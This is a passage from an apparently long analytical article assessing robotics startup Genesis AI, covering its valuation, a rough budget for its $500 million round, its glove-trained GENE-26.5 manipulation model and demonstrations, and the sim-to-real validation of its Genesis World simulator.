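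Agarwal and colleagues studied how mutual funds value older startup shares after a company issues new ones with better protection. The funds valued their older shares 43% above what the researchers' model implied, close to the price of the newest issue. In the model, the difference in value between old and new shares became negligible only with volatility above 300% a year or a holding period longer than 15 years. The researchers considered both unrealistic, though very high volatility is least implausible for an all-or-nothing company.

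The companies' later outcomes are the best evidence that doesn't depend only on a model. Of the 135 unicorns in the first paper, 51 had since been sold, gone public or closed. Those with more overstated valuations tended to do worse. An estimated overstatement 61 percentage points higher went with a chance of ending in the bottom quarter of outcomes that was 17 percentage points higher.

None of this research tests whether the newest investors were right about the business, because the method assumes they paid a fair price. If Premji Invest and its partners overestimated the market for Genesis AI's robots, adjusting for liquidation preferences would produce a lower valuation that still includes their error.

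### What $500 million could pay for

Genesis AI has not published a budget. The New Indian Express reported that the money would go towards data collection, large-scale training, robot development, customer deployments and hiring. The table gives a rough three-year budget for those plans. Its only published figure is the price of the sensor gloves, about $300 a pair according to The Next Web. The quantities and the rates for pay, computing and robots are assumptions, which readers with better figures can replace.

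| Item | Low case | High case | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $90 million | $300 million | An average of 120 people at $250,000 a year each, or 250 at $400,000, including taxes and offices |
| Computing | $53 million | $237 million | 1,000 rented AI chips at $2 an hour, or 3,000 at $3, running continuously |
| Data collection | $14 million | $119 million | 500 glove wearers at $5 an hour with new gloves each year, or 1,000 at $20 with new gloves each month |
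| Robots and spare hands | $20 million | $218 million | 300 robots at $50,000, or 1,500 at $100,000, plus nine pairs of hands per robot at $2,000 or $5,000 a pair |
| Total | About $180 million | About $870 million | |

Genesis AI is starting from much smaller numbers. It had about 60 employees in mid-2026, and Xataka reported in November that there were 30 to 40 robots and more than 100 workers collecting data. The estimate allows for spare hands because Zhou admitted that a hand lasts only a few weeks in regular use. Replacing a pair every six weeks takes about nine pairs a year.

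Gloves add little to the total, even if they are replaced monthly. Most of the data cost is paying the people who wear them. That figure is a guess, because they record while doing their ordinary jobs and may need only a small supplement. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot directly, would be far more expensive. At the reported maximum of $6,000 an hour, $500 million would buy about 83,000 hours of recordings. A hundred glove wearers, each working 1,800 hours a year, would produce that many in under six months, though a robot may learn less from an hour of glove data than from an hour of teleoperation.

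In the low case, $500 million would last more than eight years, and in the high case about 21 months. At the midpoint of the two budgets, about $525 million over three years, it would last a little under three years. The amount is therefore not obviously too large for Genesis AI's stated plans, but it would be hard to justify if the company stayed near its present size. If the company expands as planned, it will probably have to raise money again before sales can support it, so 10% is a safer assumption than 14.3% for the new investors' final stake. Robot production could use up the money fastest, since at high-case prices each additional thousand robots, with a year's supply of hands, would cost $145 million.

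## Judging the robot model from what the company has published

The low data costs in that budget depend on gloves replacing most teleoperation. Genesis AI argued that they can when it announced GENE-26.5, a model named for its release in May 2026. The announcement included films of a two-armed robot cooking, handling laboratory samples and solving a Rubik's cube. The company also published a technical article and a press release. They disagree on several points, and the article is the better guide on those because it is more careful.

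### Matching the human hand

Handling objects is unusually hard for a robot because it has to touch things whose weight, softness and slipperiness are unknown. When it picks up a tomato, an error of a few millimetres can ruin the attempt. By comparison, a robot driving through a warehouse avoids contact, and a walking robot meets much the same firm ground at every step.

Robots can't simply copy people who do this kind of work all day because their bodies are different, a problem called the embodiment gap. A laboratory technician can roll a small screw cap between a thumb and two fingers, but a robot with a two-pronged gripper has no equivalent movement. Even a five-fingered robot hand will pinch in the wrong place if its thumb is too long. Engineers usually write software to translate human movements into the robot's, a step called retargeting, but some of the detail is lost.

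Other developers narrow the gap by changing what the person does. In a June 2026 company talk on Dailymotion, a Genesis AI speaker described two such methods. Some operators steer the robot by moving a plastic exoskeleton, but they can't feel what the robot touches. Others wear robot-style grippers on their hands, but a skilled mechanic or cook can't work in them. Genesis AI's robot hand copies the human hand in size, joints and softness, so the wearer of its thin glove can work normally. In its press release, Genesis AI calls this a 1:1:1 mapping between the person's hand, the glove and the robot's hand.

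The glove tracks the position of the fingers and records touch through an electronic skin of pressure sensors. Genesis AI describes the finger tracking as "EMF-based", which probably means that sensors on the fingers use a weak electromagnetic field to work out their position. Such tracking still works when an object hides the fingers from a camera. However, nearby metal can distort the field, and many of the workplaces that interest Genesis AI are full of metal. The company has not published the glove's accuracy.

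In May, a month before the $300 price emerged, Genesis AI vice president Vivian Sun couldn't give TechRadar a price for the gloves, but said they would cost a fiftieth as much as the next product in the industry and a hundredth as much as teleoperation (*A robot hand wiping some egg off its fingers with a towel*). Genesis AI makes the hundredfold claim about hardware alone. At $300 a pair, it implies that a teleoperation rig costs about $30,000, which is plausible. An hour of data wouldn't necessarily be 100 times cheaper, because the glove wearer still has to be paid. The company also claims that the gloves collect data up to five times as efficiently as teleoperation, but that is a best case from its own tests.

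### The 200,000 hours of data

By May 2026, Genesis AI and its partners had collected more than 200,000 hours of data from three sources. Glove recordings track hand movements most accurately and are the only source that captures touch. Video from head-mounted cameras shows ordinary work in many settings, but held objects often hide the fingers. Internet video, usually filmed by someone other than the person working, covers almost every kind of manual work but with the least useful detail.

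The company hasn't said how the total divides between these sources, but most of the 200,000 hours are probably video. Internet video is easy to copy, whereas an hour of glove data takes a person an hour to record. Recording 200,000 hours with gloves would take 111 people working full-time for a year, at 1,800 hours each. Genesis AI was about 17 months old when it published the figure, and it was still arranging with partners to put the glove into workplaces.

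In the June talk, the speaker said the glove would let the company reach tens of millions of hours. Even ten million hours would take about 5,600 people wearing gloves full-time for a year. At the $5–20 an hour assumed in the budget above, that would cost $50–200 million, or 10–40% of the new money. The round could therefore pay for only the lower end of that range.

### Flow matching

The model has to turn all this material into movements, and often more than one movement would work. To reach a mug behind a bottle, for example, a robot can go round the left or the right. A network trained to predict one best answer tends to average its examples, and the average of left and right would hit the bottle. Genesis AI uses flow matching, which selects one movement from the range of plausible ones instead of averaging them.

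Flow matching teaches a network to turn random noise into realistic data. A developer starts with a recorded movement, written as a list of numbers x₁, such as the angle of every joint over the next second. The training program then draws an equally long list of random numbers, x₀, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

Here t is a number between 0 and 1. When t is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when t is 1 it is the recorded movement. The direction from the noise to the recording is always x₁ − x₀. The network, v, receives the mixture, the value of t and the context c, such as camera images and a spoken or written instruction, and has to predict that direction. Training makes its average squared error as small as possible:

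loss = average of ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

For a single joint, suppose the recorded angle is 30 degrees and the random number is −10. A quarter of the way along, the mixture is 0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0, and the right answer is 30 − (−10) = 40. The mixture alone isn't enough to determine that answer, because other recordings mixed with other noise can also give 0. The network therefore learns the average direction across them, which is vague near the noise and more specific near the finished movement.

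To produce a new movement, the robot's computer draws fresh noise and follows the network's directions in small steps until t reaches 1. Some starting points lead to the left of the bottle, others lead to the right, and very few lead in between. This is the simplest version of the method. Genesis AI hasn't published its formula, so it may use a variant.

### Filling in missing inputs

The company applies flow matching to more than movements. Its model learns which images, words, hand positions, touch readings and movements tend to occur together over time. Few recordings contain all of these, and internet video has no touch readings. One common solution is to calculate the loss only for the parts a recording contains, so incomplete recordings still improve the model.

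Once the model is trained, a developer supplies whatever is known and the model generates the rest from noise. To control a robot, it generates a movement from the current camera images and an instruction. It can also infer the movement between two successive images, which makes ordinary video more useful as training data, or predict the images that would follow a planned movement. Other developers are pursuing similar ideas. Vietnam Investment Review's *Tianji Intelligence displays 21 degree robotic hand at CoRL* (2026) describes a new Nvidia model, GR00T 2, that predicts video and robot actions together and has learned from hand movements recorded with a wearable device.

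The filled-in parts are still guesses. A model trained on data from many people in gloves squeezing tomatoes can make a good estimate of the force in a silent video of someone else doing it. It has much less information about a closed drinks can, which looks the same full or empty until somebody lifts it. How well the model fills such gaps depends on how much glove data it was trained on, and the company hasn't published that amount.

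### Teaching the model a particular task

General training on human recordings isn't yet enough for the model to do a new job, so Genesis AI also fine-tunes it on recordings from the robot itself. The company says this took less than an hour of robot data for most of the difficult skills in its films, or fewer than 200 examples for a skill lasting under 20 seconds.

The figure of an hour of robot data covers only one skill. Soha's *Robot đã biết nấu ăn và chơi piano*, a Vietnamese account of Zhou's remarks in May, reports that a complex skill of about 30 seconds took a few hours of human data and less than half an hour of robot data. The cooking film lasts four minutes, the length of eight such skills, so at the same rate it would have needed up to four hours of robot data and perhaps several days of human recordings. A customer who needs one repeated skill might get a robot working within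 a week, but one with 30 product variants might wait much longer unless skills carry over between variants.

Zhou also acknowledged that the system needed training for each task. This is consistent with the company's claim that a single model performed nearly all of them, because developers can train one model on the data from every task. But it still falls far short of what the company calls instant deployment, in which a robot starts useful work in a new place with almost no preparation.

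Genesis AI has published some evidence of progress towards that goal. It tested the model on new tasks kept out of the general training, with 20–30 minutes of data for each. It found that versions trained on more human data learned these tasks faster and eventually performed better. Larger models also predicted recorded movements more accurately. Prediction is a weak test for a robot, since a small error changes what the robot sees next and can lead to a bigger one. The company therefore relies mainly on simulated trials, which are covered in the next section.

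### Control of the arms

A model can output the right movement and still fail if the arm carries it out late or inaccurately. Teleoperation partly hides this problem because an operator who sees the arm lagging learns to steer ahead of it, and a model trained on the recordings learns to do the same. Recordings of human hands contain no robot lag, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to compensate for it.

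Genesis AI therefore replaced the supplier's control software on its robot arms, and it reports improvements in two tests. When an arm traced a circle 15 cm across in four seconds, the average error fell from about 20 mm to about 2 mm. When a single joint followed a wave-like motion, the delay fell from roughly 80 milliseconds to 9, and then to about 3 with more tuning.

The distance the hand falls behind is its speed multiplied by the delay. The circle's circumference is 471 mm (π × 150 mm), so the hand moves at about 118 mm a second.

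| Control software | Delay | Distance behind on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's default | 80 milliseconds | 9.4 mm |
| Genesis AI's | 9 milliseconds | 1.1 mm |
| Genesis AI's, after more tuning | 3 milliseconds | 0.4 mm |

A hand that trails by 9 mm will miss a test tube, but it may well hit the tube if it trails by only 1 mm. The difference grows with speed. At a metre a second, an ordinary speed for a person reaching across a table, the hand would trail by 80 mm with the default software and 9 mm with Genesis AI's.

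If the delays from the joint test also applied to the circle, they would explain about half of the error in each case. The rest would have to come from something else, such as the arm sagging or cutting the curve. This estimate assumes the company measured how far the hand was from where it should have been at each moment. It may instead have measured the distance to the nearest point on the circle, which would be zero for a hand that only lags, because it would still trace a perfect circle. The company hasn't said which distance it used.

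The tenfold improvement is believable and useful, but Genesis AI compared its own tuned software with a supplier's default settings, which another customer might also have improved. The company tested arms both times and gives no equivalent figures for the fingers, which do the most delicate work.

### What each demonstration shows

Genesis AI says the robot worked without remote control and the videos run at real speed. The company chose the tasks to test different abilities, including precision, timing, tool use and coordinating many points of contact.

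| Demonstration | What the robot does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Completes more than 20 steps in four minutes, including cracking an egg with one hand and slicing a tomato held in the other | The hardest steps failed about half the time |
| Laboratory work | Picks up a pipette, transfers liquid, screws on a 1 cm cap and loads a centrifuge | Whether it transferred the right volume |
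| Rubik's cube | Turns the cube in the air with two hands | A separate program chose the moves |
| Smoothie | Handles solid, soft and liquid ingredients, then unwraps a straw and flips it round | How often it damages the thin, see-through wrapper |
| Sorting | Holds four objects in one hand and drops each into its own bin | Whether this is faster than an ordinary gripper |
| Wiring | Bundles loose cables, hangs them on stands and tapes them | Speed and defect rate on a real production line |
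| Piano | Plays excerpts from two fast pieces | A separately trained model did the playing |

The cooking and wiring videos are the strongest evidence of general ability. Cables and tape lie differently each time, so a robot can't just replay a recorded movement. Cooking combines force, tools and both hands over a long sequence in which each mistake makes the next step harder. The laboratory video may matter more commercially, since technicians handle pipettes all day, but a laboratory would first want to know how accurately the robot measured the liquid.

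The Rubik's cube demonstration shows impressive finger control. The robot has to turn one layer at a time while keeping the rest still, without a special fixture to hold the cube. Genesis AI believes its robot is the first general-purpose two-armed robot to do this. However, conventional solving software, rather than the model, chose each move and passed it to the model as an instruction in words. In its press release, the company misleadingly credits the same demonstration with "high-speed reasoning".

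The piano playing is evidence about the control software but reveals little about GENE-26.5, because the company trained a separate network for it in simulation, by trial and error, with human performances as a guide. The press release nevertheless lists the piano among GENE-26.5's skills, and The Next Web wrote in June that a single model had performed it along with the other tasks. The piano network is also an exception to the company's statement that it had not yet trained its models on simulated data. Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* gives the playing speed as about 130 keystrokes a minute, or roughly two a second, which would be slow for such music. Soha gives 130 beats a minute, which is a more likely reading of the same figure.

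### Whose hands were in the films

Sun told TechRadar that the hands in the films were proprietary to Genesis AI. But in its technical article, the company writes that GENE-26.5 "currently runs on a hardware platform" that could be closer to the human hand, and presents its own Genesis Hand 1.0 as the next step. This suggests that the films show a different hand.

The robot was reportedly using Wuji hands, which are made by a Chinese company. This is plausible but unconfirmed. ZDNet Korea's *中 판모터, 20자유도 로봇 손 '우지핸드' 공개* describes the first Wuji Hand as the size and weight of a human hand, with 20 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, each separately powered. The design was available months before Genesis AI made its films. Notebookcheck also gives 20 degrees of freedom for the hand in the films, but Genesis AI gives the same number for Genesis Hand 1.0, so the number doesn't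 show which hand the robot used.

中金在线's *与明势创投黄明明，聊聊舞肌“死磕”的非共识* (2026), a flattering profile of Wuji and its first institutional investor, celebrates Nvidia's use of the newer Wuji Hand 2 in a reference robot but doesn't mention Genesis AI. This is only weak evidence against the report, because suppliers often agree to keep customers' names private. The films may not help much in identifying the hand either, since TechRadar noticed that the robot wore latex gloves while it handled the egg. A buyer could find out by asking Genesis AI for the hand's maker and model number.

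If the hands came from a supplier, the films are better evidence for the model and the control software, which worked with a hand that wasn't made to match the glove, but they are no evidence for Genesis Hand 1.0. The company's claim that its own hand makes the transfer from human movement "near-lossless" would still be untested in public. That claim matters to the valuation because competitors can also buy a Wuji Hand and a data-collection glove from Wuji.

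### Success rates and missing evidence

Genesis AI's technical article gives no success rates for the filmed tasks, but the company gave rough figures to Business Insider. According to Notebookcheck, many individual steps worked 90–95% of the time, while cracking an egg with one hand and moving sliced tomato on a knife worked only 50–60% of the time. The robot moved at 60–70% of human speed. In the press release, Zhou said that robots could now do what only human hands could, and "do it reliably, at scale", but the success rates for the egg and tomato steps are too low to call reliable.

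Rates for single steps also make a long task look easier than it is. Suppose the cooking sequence has 20 steps, of which 18 succeed 92.5% of the time and two succeed 55% of the time. If every step has to work at the first attempt, and failures are independent, the chance of completing the whole sequence is:

0.925¹⁸ × 0.55² ≈ 7%

The lower end of each range gives about 4%, and the upper end about 14%. At those rates, the company would have needed between 7 and 27 attempts, on average, to film one complete run. The true rate is higher if the robot can recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a piece of tomato it has dropped. To finish a 20-step job 99% of the time without recovering from any mistakes, a robot would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 steps.

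A demonstration film isn't meant to prove factory reliability, and a robot that succeeds occasionally at something new may improve quickly. But a customer or investor would need several facts that Genesis AI hasn't published:

- Success rates for whole tasks, with the number of attempts. A rate of 95% from 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%.
- A count of failures by type, including how many needed a person to step in. Dropping a cable costs a few seconds, but breaking a sample may cost a day's work.
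- Results with unfamiliar objects, lighting and rooms, separate from those used for fine-tuning.
- Tests by someone outside the company. The press release quotes Eric Schmidt and Vinod Khosla in praise of the technology, but both are investors.
- A comparison with another company's model on the same robot, which would separate the quality of the model from that of the hardware.
- The share of glove recordings in the 200,000 hours, and how much worse the model performs without them.

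Genesis could easily provide some of this. If a robot completes a task 300 times in a row without failing, its true success rate is very likely above 99%. Running a task as long as the cooking sequence 300 times would take 20 hours of robot time, plus the time needed to reset the kitchen. An investor considering $500 million could reasonably have asked for such a test in private, and Premji Invest and its partners may have seen one.

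### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum company iRobot, made the best-known argument against this kind of project in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He argued that robots can't learn dexterity from videos of people, because video doesn't capture touch, the sense people rely on most when they use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light contact, including about a thousand at each fingertip. People with numb fingertips struggle to pick up and strike a match, even though they can see it.

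Brooks also questioned the comparison with language models. Computers learned to recognise speech and images from huge amounts of data, but engineers already knew how to record sound and pictures in a form that kept what mattered to people. They have no similar tradition of recording touch. He thinks more video won't help, because video doesn't capture touch information.

Genesis AI added touch sensors to its glove because it considers video incomplete, and it says that the glove a person wears and the robot's hand can share the same sensing. If that works, the model can learn that a certain pressure should come before a certain movement, and then detect that pressure through the robot's hand when it controls the robot.

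The glove is only a partial answer. Touch readings probably make up a small part of the training data, and the company hasn't published how many sensors the glove has or whether they detect slipping and vibration as well as pressure. It also hasn't said whether the hands in the films had touch sensors. A robot without them might still benefit from a model trained on touch, but it couldn't detect an egg beginning to slip. The glove may also dull wearers' sense of touch and make them handle things a little differently while recording.

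Other evidence suggests that robots can do more without touch than Brooks's argument implies. In an interview with Scientific American, a visitor to Physical Intelligence described being surprised that its robots had no force sensing. After enough demonstrations, they could insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras. This doesn't show that robots can learn from videos of people, because Physical Intelligence's trainers teleoperated the robots hundreds of times for a task. The recordings of those sessions included the robot's own movements, which removes the embodiment gap and some of the uncertainty about force.

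The weakest steps in Genesis AI's films fit Brooks's account fairly well. Cracking an egg in one hand and balancing wet tomato on a blade both depend on force that a camera can barely detect. Both are also difficult, so the failures don't prove that touch was the problem. Genesis AI has the equipment to test this directly by running the same model with its touch readings switched on and then off.

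### The people who wear the gloves

Little is known about the 100 or more workers who produce the data. According to Xataka, they are spread around the world and wear headsets with built-in cameras as well as the gloves. Genesis AI hasn't published who employs them, what they earn, whether they may refuse or who owns the recordings.

There seem to be two kinds of recording. In the first, which Sun described to TechRadar, trainers repeat a task such as cracking an egg hundreds of times. For the second, Gervet wanted laboratory technicians and factory workers to wear the glove during their normal jobs, according to a TechCrunch interview reproduced in AIChief's *Khosla backed robotics startup Genesis AI has gone full stack demo shows*. He compared the glove to the light safety gloves that many already use. Sun gave the example of jet engine repair, which nobody could stage in a robotics laboratory.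 The company eventually hopes to mass-produce the glove and send it to businesses and homes.

Recording people at work costs less than paying trainers and produces more varied data, but it needs the workers' cooperation. TechCrunch asked whether workers would be happy to wear gloves and cameras that could train robots to replace them. The concern follows from the company's pitch, in which it measured its market by the value of physical labour not yet automated. In the June talk, the Genesis AI speaker said that robots would coexist with people and make everyone more productive. That may prove true for some jobs, particularly where employers can't find enough staff, but it doesn't assure technicians that their own jobs are safe.

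Workers who expect to lose their jobs could also raise the cost of the plan. They may decline to take part, ask for a share of the proceeds or leave out the tricks that make them good at their work. Head cameras also film colleagues who never agreed to wear one. If Genesis AI has to pay full wages instead of a small supplement, ten million hours of recordings would cost $200 million at $20 an hour, and more in the American factories and laboratories it hopes to serve.

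## Judging the simulator and its test results

Paying people to record more hand movements only makes sense if the recordings improve the model. Genesis AI measures that improvement mostly on virtual copies of its robots in its simulator, Genesis World, because a thorough test on real robots takes weeks. How accurately the company can judge its progress therefore depends on how closely the simulator matches a physical robot.

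### The argument over speed

Genesis World started as Genesis, a free simulator that an international group of researchers released in December 2024. The developers said it could calculate 43 million steps a second, which is 430,000 times faster than real time if each step covers a hundredth of a second. According to The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality*, this speed was for simple simulations. It also combines the steps from thousands of copies of a scene running side by side. With 30,000 copies, each virtual robot would move only about 14 times faster than a real one.

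Stone Tao, who works on a competing simulator called ManiSkill, argued in a blog post that Genesis was about 150 times slower than its developers claimed, which would be roughly 290,000 steps a second. Much of the disagreement was about what the virtual robot should be doing during the test. The developers' headline figure came from a robot arm in a static setting, which requires little calculation. When a gripper picks something up, the simulator has to calculate new contact forces at every step.

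The developers replied with a longer set of tests that included moving arms, collisions and grasping. According to Simulately's *Genesis*, a page in an online guide to robot simulators, they measured speeds up to 8.8 times ManiSkill's when a gripper held an object and followed a path. *A Survey* (2025) cites public benchmarks in which Genesis ran 2.7 to 11.8 times faster than Isaac Gym, an older Nvidia simulator, but those probably came from the developers too. Running faster than competitors is also a much weaker claim than running at 430,000 times real time.

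Better evidence came in July 2026, when Zhang, Yuan and colleagues published *GPUSimBench*, which ran seven simulators on the same graphics card. In one scene a robot arm moved at random, and in another a stack of 27 cubes fell to the ground. To test accuracy, they also rolled a steel ball down a real ramp into a stack of 2 cm wooden cubes and compared the cubes' final positions with each simulator's prediction. The table shows five of the seven simulators.

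| Simulator | Moving arm, steps a second | Falling cubes, steps a second | Average error in the ramp test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11.1 million | 22,000 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3.5 million | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1.9 million | 5,000 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1.9 million | 472,000 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 0.1 million | 74,000 | 2.5 cm |

These results suggest that both sides were partly right. In the arm test, Genesis was the fastest simulator, at about 111,000 times real time. In the cube test, it ran at only 223 times real time, and Isaac Lab was 21 times faster. Genesis AI still advertises in its documentation speeds up to 10–80 times those of other simulators that run on graphics chips. The arm test partly supports that claim, since Genesis led by a factor of 3 to 82 depending on the competitor, but the cube test contradicts it.

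In the ramp test, Genesis misplaced the cubes by more than twice their width on average, nearly double ManiSkill's error. This is only a rough guide to the simulator's present accuracy, because a collapsing stack magnifies tiny differences and Zhang and colleagues used a version from before the company's rebuild. Only Genesis and MJX produced the same result every time. This helps when comparing robot models, because differences in score can't come from randomness in the simulator.

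### From producing data to testing models

When Genesis AI launched, it planned to train its models partly on simulated data. Kanu Gulati of Khosla Ventures praised its "best-in-class simulation data" and thought owning the whole data pipeline gave the company a unique advantage.

By May 2026, Genesis AI was instead using simulation to test models trained on real data, partly because of cost. The company had also learned that producing useful simulated data requires inventing tasks, defining success and generating competent movements, as well as good physics. It automated those steps, but the data still needed a lot of work before it resembled the situations its robots would encounter. It also reasoned that simulation is of little use for any purpose until virtual robots behave like real ones, and that testing was the most direct way to find out whether they did.

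Another reason was that training and testing a model in the same simulator can inflate its score. Suppose the simulator makes a robot's fingertips slightly too sticky. A model that trains there can learn to hold a tomato too loosely and still score well, because the virtual tomato never slips. If the test uses the same simulator, nobody notices the mistake until a real robot drops a tomato. A model trained only on real recordings can't learn to rely on the simulator's error, so a higher score is more likely to reflect real improvement.

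Keeping the two apart only partly solves the problem. If the company builds 50 versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best in simulation, it will tend to select versions that happen to suit the simulator, even though none of them trained there. Only regular trials on real robots protect against this.

The change is sensible, but the company loses an advantage that one of its lead investors had cited, while others are using simulated data successfully. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia and several universities that turns a video of a scene into a simulation. A model trained only on the system's simulated data put a pot on a real stove in 99% of attempts. But on real tasks that the simulated data didn't cover, the best model succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 26% for one trained without that data. This fits Genesis AI's view that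 simulated data is useful but hard to match to the variety of real work.

Genesis AI plans to eventually use simulation for training as well as testing, letting models practise by trial and error as developers of language models do with software tasks. Its simulated scores would then be weaker evidence of progress, unless it tested those models in a different simulator or ran more real-world trials.

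### How the simulated tests work

Comparing a model's predictions with recorded movements is called open-loop evaluation, because the model's output doesn't affect its next input. In closed-loop evaluation, the model controls a real or virtual robot and has to respond to the results of its own actions. If it nudges a cup on the way to a plate, the next image shows the cup in its new place. Genesis AI found that open-loop scores barely distinguished between models that performed differently on real robots.

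A closed-loop test in simulation is useful only if the sim-to-real gap is small. The gap can come from a virtual camera that shows the wrong shadows or virtual joints that have too little friction. It can also come from ignoring the delay in the real arm's control software, in which case the virtual hand would grasp a test tube that the real hand would miss.

The company locates such errors by running the simulator and a physical robot side by side from the same starting position. Engineers can then replace one input at a time, for example by giving the model simulated camera images while the real arm moves. If the behaviour changes, the images are the likely cause. This is a good method because counting successes and failures alone wouldn't show what to fix.

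The company also rewrote much of the simulator for version 1.0. A new program called Nyx draws images by tracing the paths of light, and a new way of calculating contact prevents objects from passing through each other. Genesis AI reports that this contact method runs up to 103 times faster than the traditional form of the same technique in complex scenes. The simulator's virtual robots include the Wuji hand, which slightly supports the report that real Wuji hands appeared in the company's films.

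The company says its simulator's "reality gap" is 45% smaller than that of the next-best simulator, which it doesn't name. The figure comes from FID, a statistical measure of how closely two sets of images resemble each other, so it shows that the simulator's images look realistic but not that its physics is accurate, for example that a virtual egg cracks under the right force.

### The validation study

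Genesis AI compared simulation with reality by running three models, called Small, Medium and Large, on 14 tasks. It ran 200 episodes, or attempts, per task in simulation and another 200 on real robots. If each model made its own 200 attempts, the real-world tests totaled 8,400 attempts. This is a strength, because most research relies on a small number of trials, such as 20–40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

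The company reported two results:

- a Pearson correlation of 0.8996, with a 95% interval of 0.7439 to 0.9314
- a mean maximum rank violation of 0.0166, with a 95% interval of 0.0102 to 0.0474.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line. Each pair here is a success rate in simulation and the corresponding rate in reality. The correlation is 1 if all the pairs lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship.

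Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed the second measure because correlation has two weaknesses. It penalises a simulator that ranks every model correctly but whose scores follow a curve, and it can swing widely when the models are almost equally good. They argued that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce exact success rates, as long as a model that does better in simulation also does better in reality. Their measure therefore asks how much real performance a developer could lose by trusting the simulator's ranking:

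MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

N is the number of models. V(i, j) is the difference between the real success rates of models i and j if the simulator ranks them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The formula takes the largest V(i, j) for each model i and averages these values over all the models, so a perfect ranking gives zero.

Here is an example with invented success rates:

| Model | Real robot | Simulation | Worst ranking mistake |
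|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 0.10 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 0.10 |
| C | 40% | 30% | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks B above A, whose real success rate is 10 points higher. Both models therefore have a worst mistake of 0.10. C is last in both columns, so its worst mistake is zero. The mean maximum rank violation is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.067, and the Pearson correlation is 0.93.

### Limits of the two figures

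In that example the correlation is higher than Genesis AI's, yet the simulator ranks the wrong model first and underestimates every model by 5–20 percentage points. Genesis AI writes that simulation "correlates with on-hardware rollouts at 89%", which encourages readers to mistake a correlation of 0.9 for 90% accuracy. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in real success rates that a straight-line fit to the simulated rates accounts for. That share is 81%, or between 55% and 87% across the company's interval.

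The correlation may also owe a lot to differences between tasks. The company's chart probably has 42 points, one for each model on each task. Any reasonable simulator will find that picking up a block is easier than cracking an egg, and agreement of that kind raises the correlation without helping anyone choose a model. Suppose two models each attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| Task | Model | Real robot | Simulation |
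|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 92% | 88% |
| Easy | B | 88% | 92% |
| Hard | A | 32% | 28% |
| Hard | B | 28% | 32% |

The simulator ranks the wrong model higher both times, but the correlation is 0.99. The mean maximum rank violation is low, at 0.04, because A is only slightly better, and it also lies within the company's interval. A developer therefore couldn't tell from either figure that the simulator can't separate two similar models. Similar models are also hard to separate in real trials. With 200 attempts each and success rates near 80%, two models have to differ by about 8 percentage points before the difference is clearly more than luck.

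Three models are also very few for testing a ranking, because they can finish in only six orders and a random guess would be right one time in six. Judging by their names, these three differ in size, which makes the order even easier to guess, since larger models usually perform better. A developer more often has to choose between two models of the same size with slightly different training data, so a comparison of ten such models would be much more convincing.

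Genesis AI chose the 14 tasks itself, and its normal test covers hundreds. It hasn't said whether its engineers had already used the 14 to adjust the simulator. If they had, the match would probably be worse on the other tasks. The published intervals appear to reflect only random variation between attempts, not how much the results might change with other tasks or models.

The study measures how accurately the simulator predicts the robot's results, which doesn't show how capable the robot is. The correlation could be the same if the robot failed nearly every task and the simulator correctly predicted those failures, and the company didn't publish the success rates behind its chart.

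### Other tests of robot models in simulation

Results like Genesis AI's are no longer unusual. Ranawaka and colleagues, whose system also produces simulated tests, compared five models on seven tasks. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of teaching robots partly from videos of people, which is closer to Genesis AI's approach. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators using the same five models. REALM was the best, and the table shows its results before and after the models had some extra training in the simulator.

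| Simulated test | Models or methods | Tasks | Pearson correlation | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis World | 3 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.017 |
| SimFoundry | 5 | 7 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| H2RBench | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| REALM | 5 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.030 |
| REALM, after extra training | 5 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.015 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a test that includes both very easy and very hard tasks tends to produce a higher correlation. But they suggest that Genesis World is among the best simulators for this purpose, though not clearly ahead. Its result would be more impressive if the robots used five-fingered hands, which touch an object in many places at once, instead of the simpler grippers common in research. Genesis AI didn't specify which hands it used.

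The other two simulators in the REALM comparison did worse, with average correlations of 0.73 and 0.40. The 0.40 was for SIMPLER, for which Li and colleagues had reported a strong correlation two years earlier with older models. A simulator that works well for one generation of models may therefore need checking again for the next.

Results can also depend on who runs the test. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *PolaRiS* an average correlation of 0.9 for their own simulator, after training the models a little on simulated images. Ranawaka and colleagues tested PolaRiS without that step and got a correlation of about 0.3 at most, more than 0.59 below their own. Genesis AI used no simulated training, which makes its 0.90 correlation harder to achieve and more credible as a measure of the simulator. But nobody outside the company took part in the study, and the PolaRiS case shows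 how much an outside test could change the result.

A little training in the simulator can be legitimate because it can help a model handle slightly artificial-looking images, so that the test measures its skill at the task. In the REALM experiments, the simulated results matched reality best with ten demonstrations per task. With 20, the models adapted too closely to the simulator, and their weaknesses no longer resembled those of the real robots.

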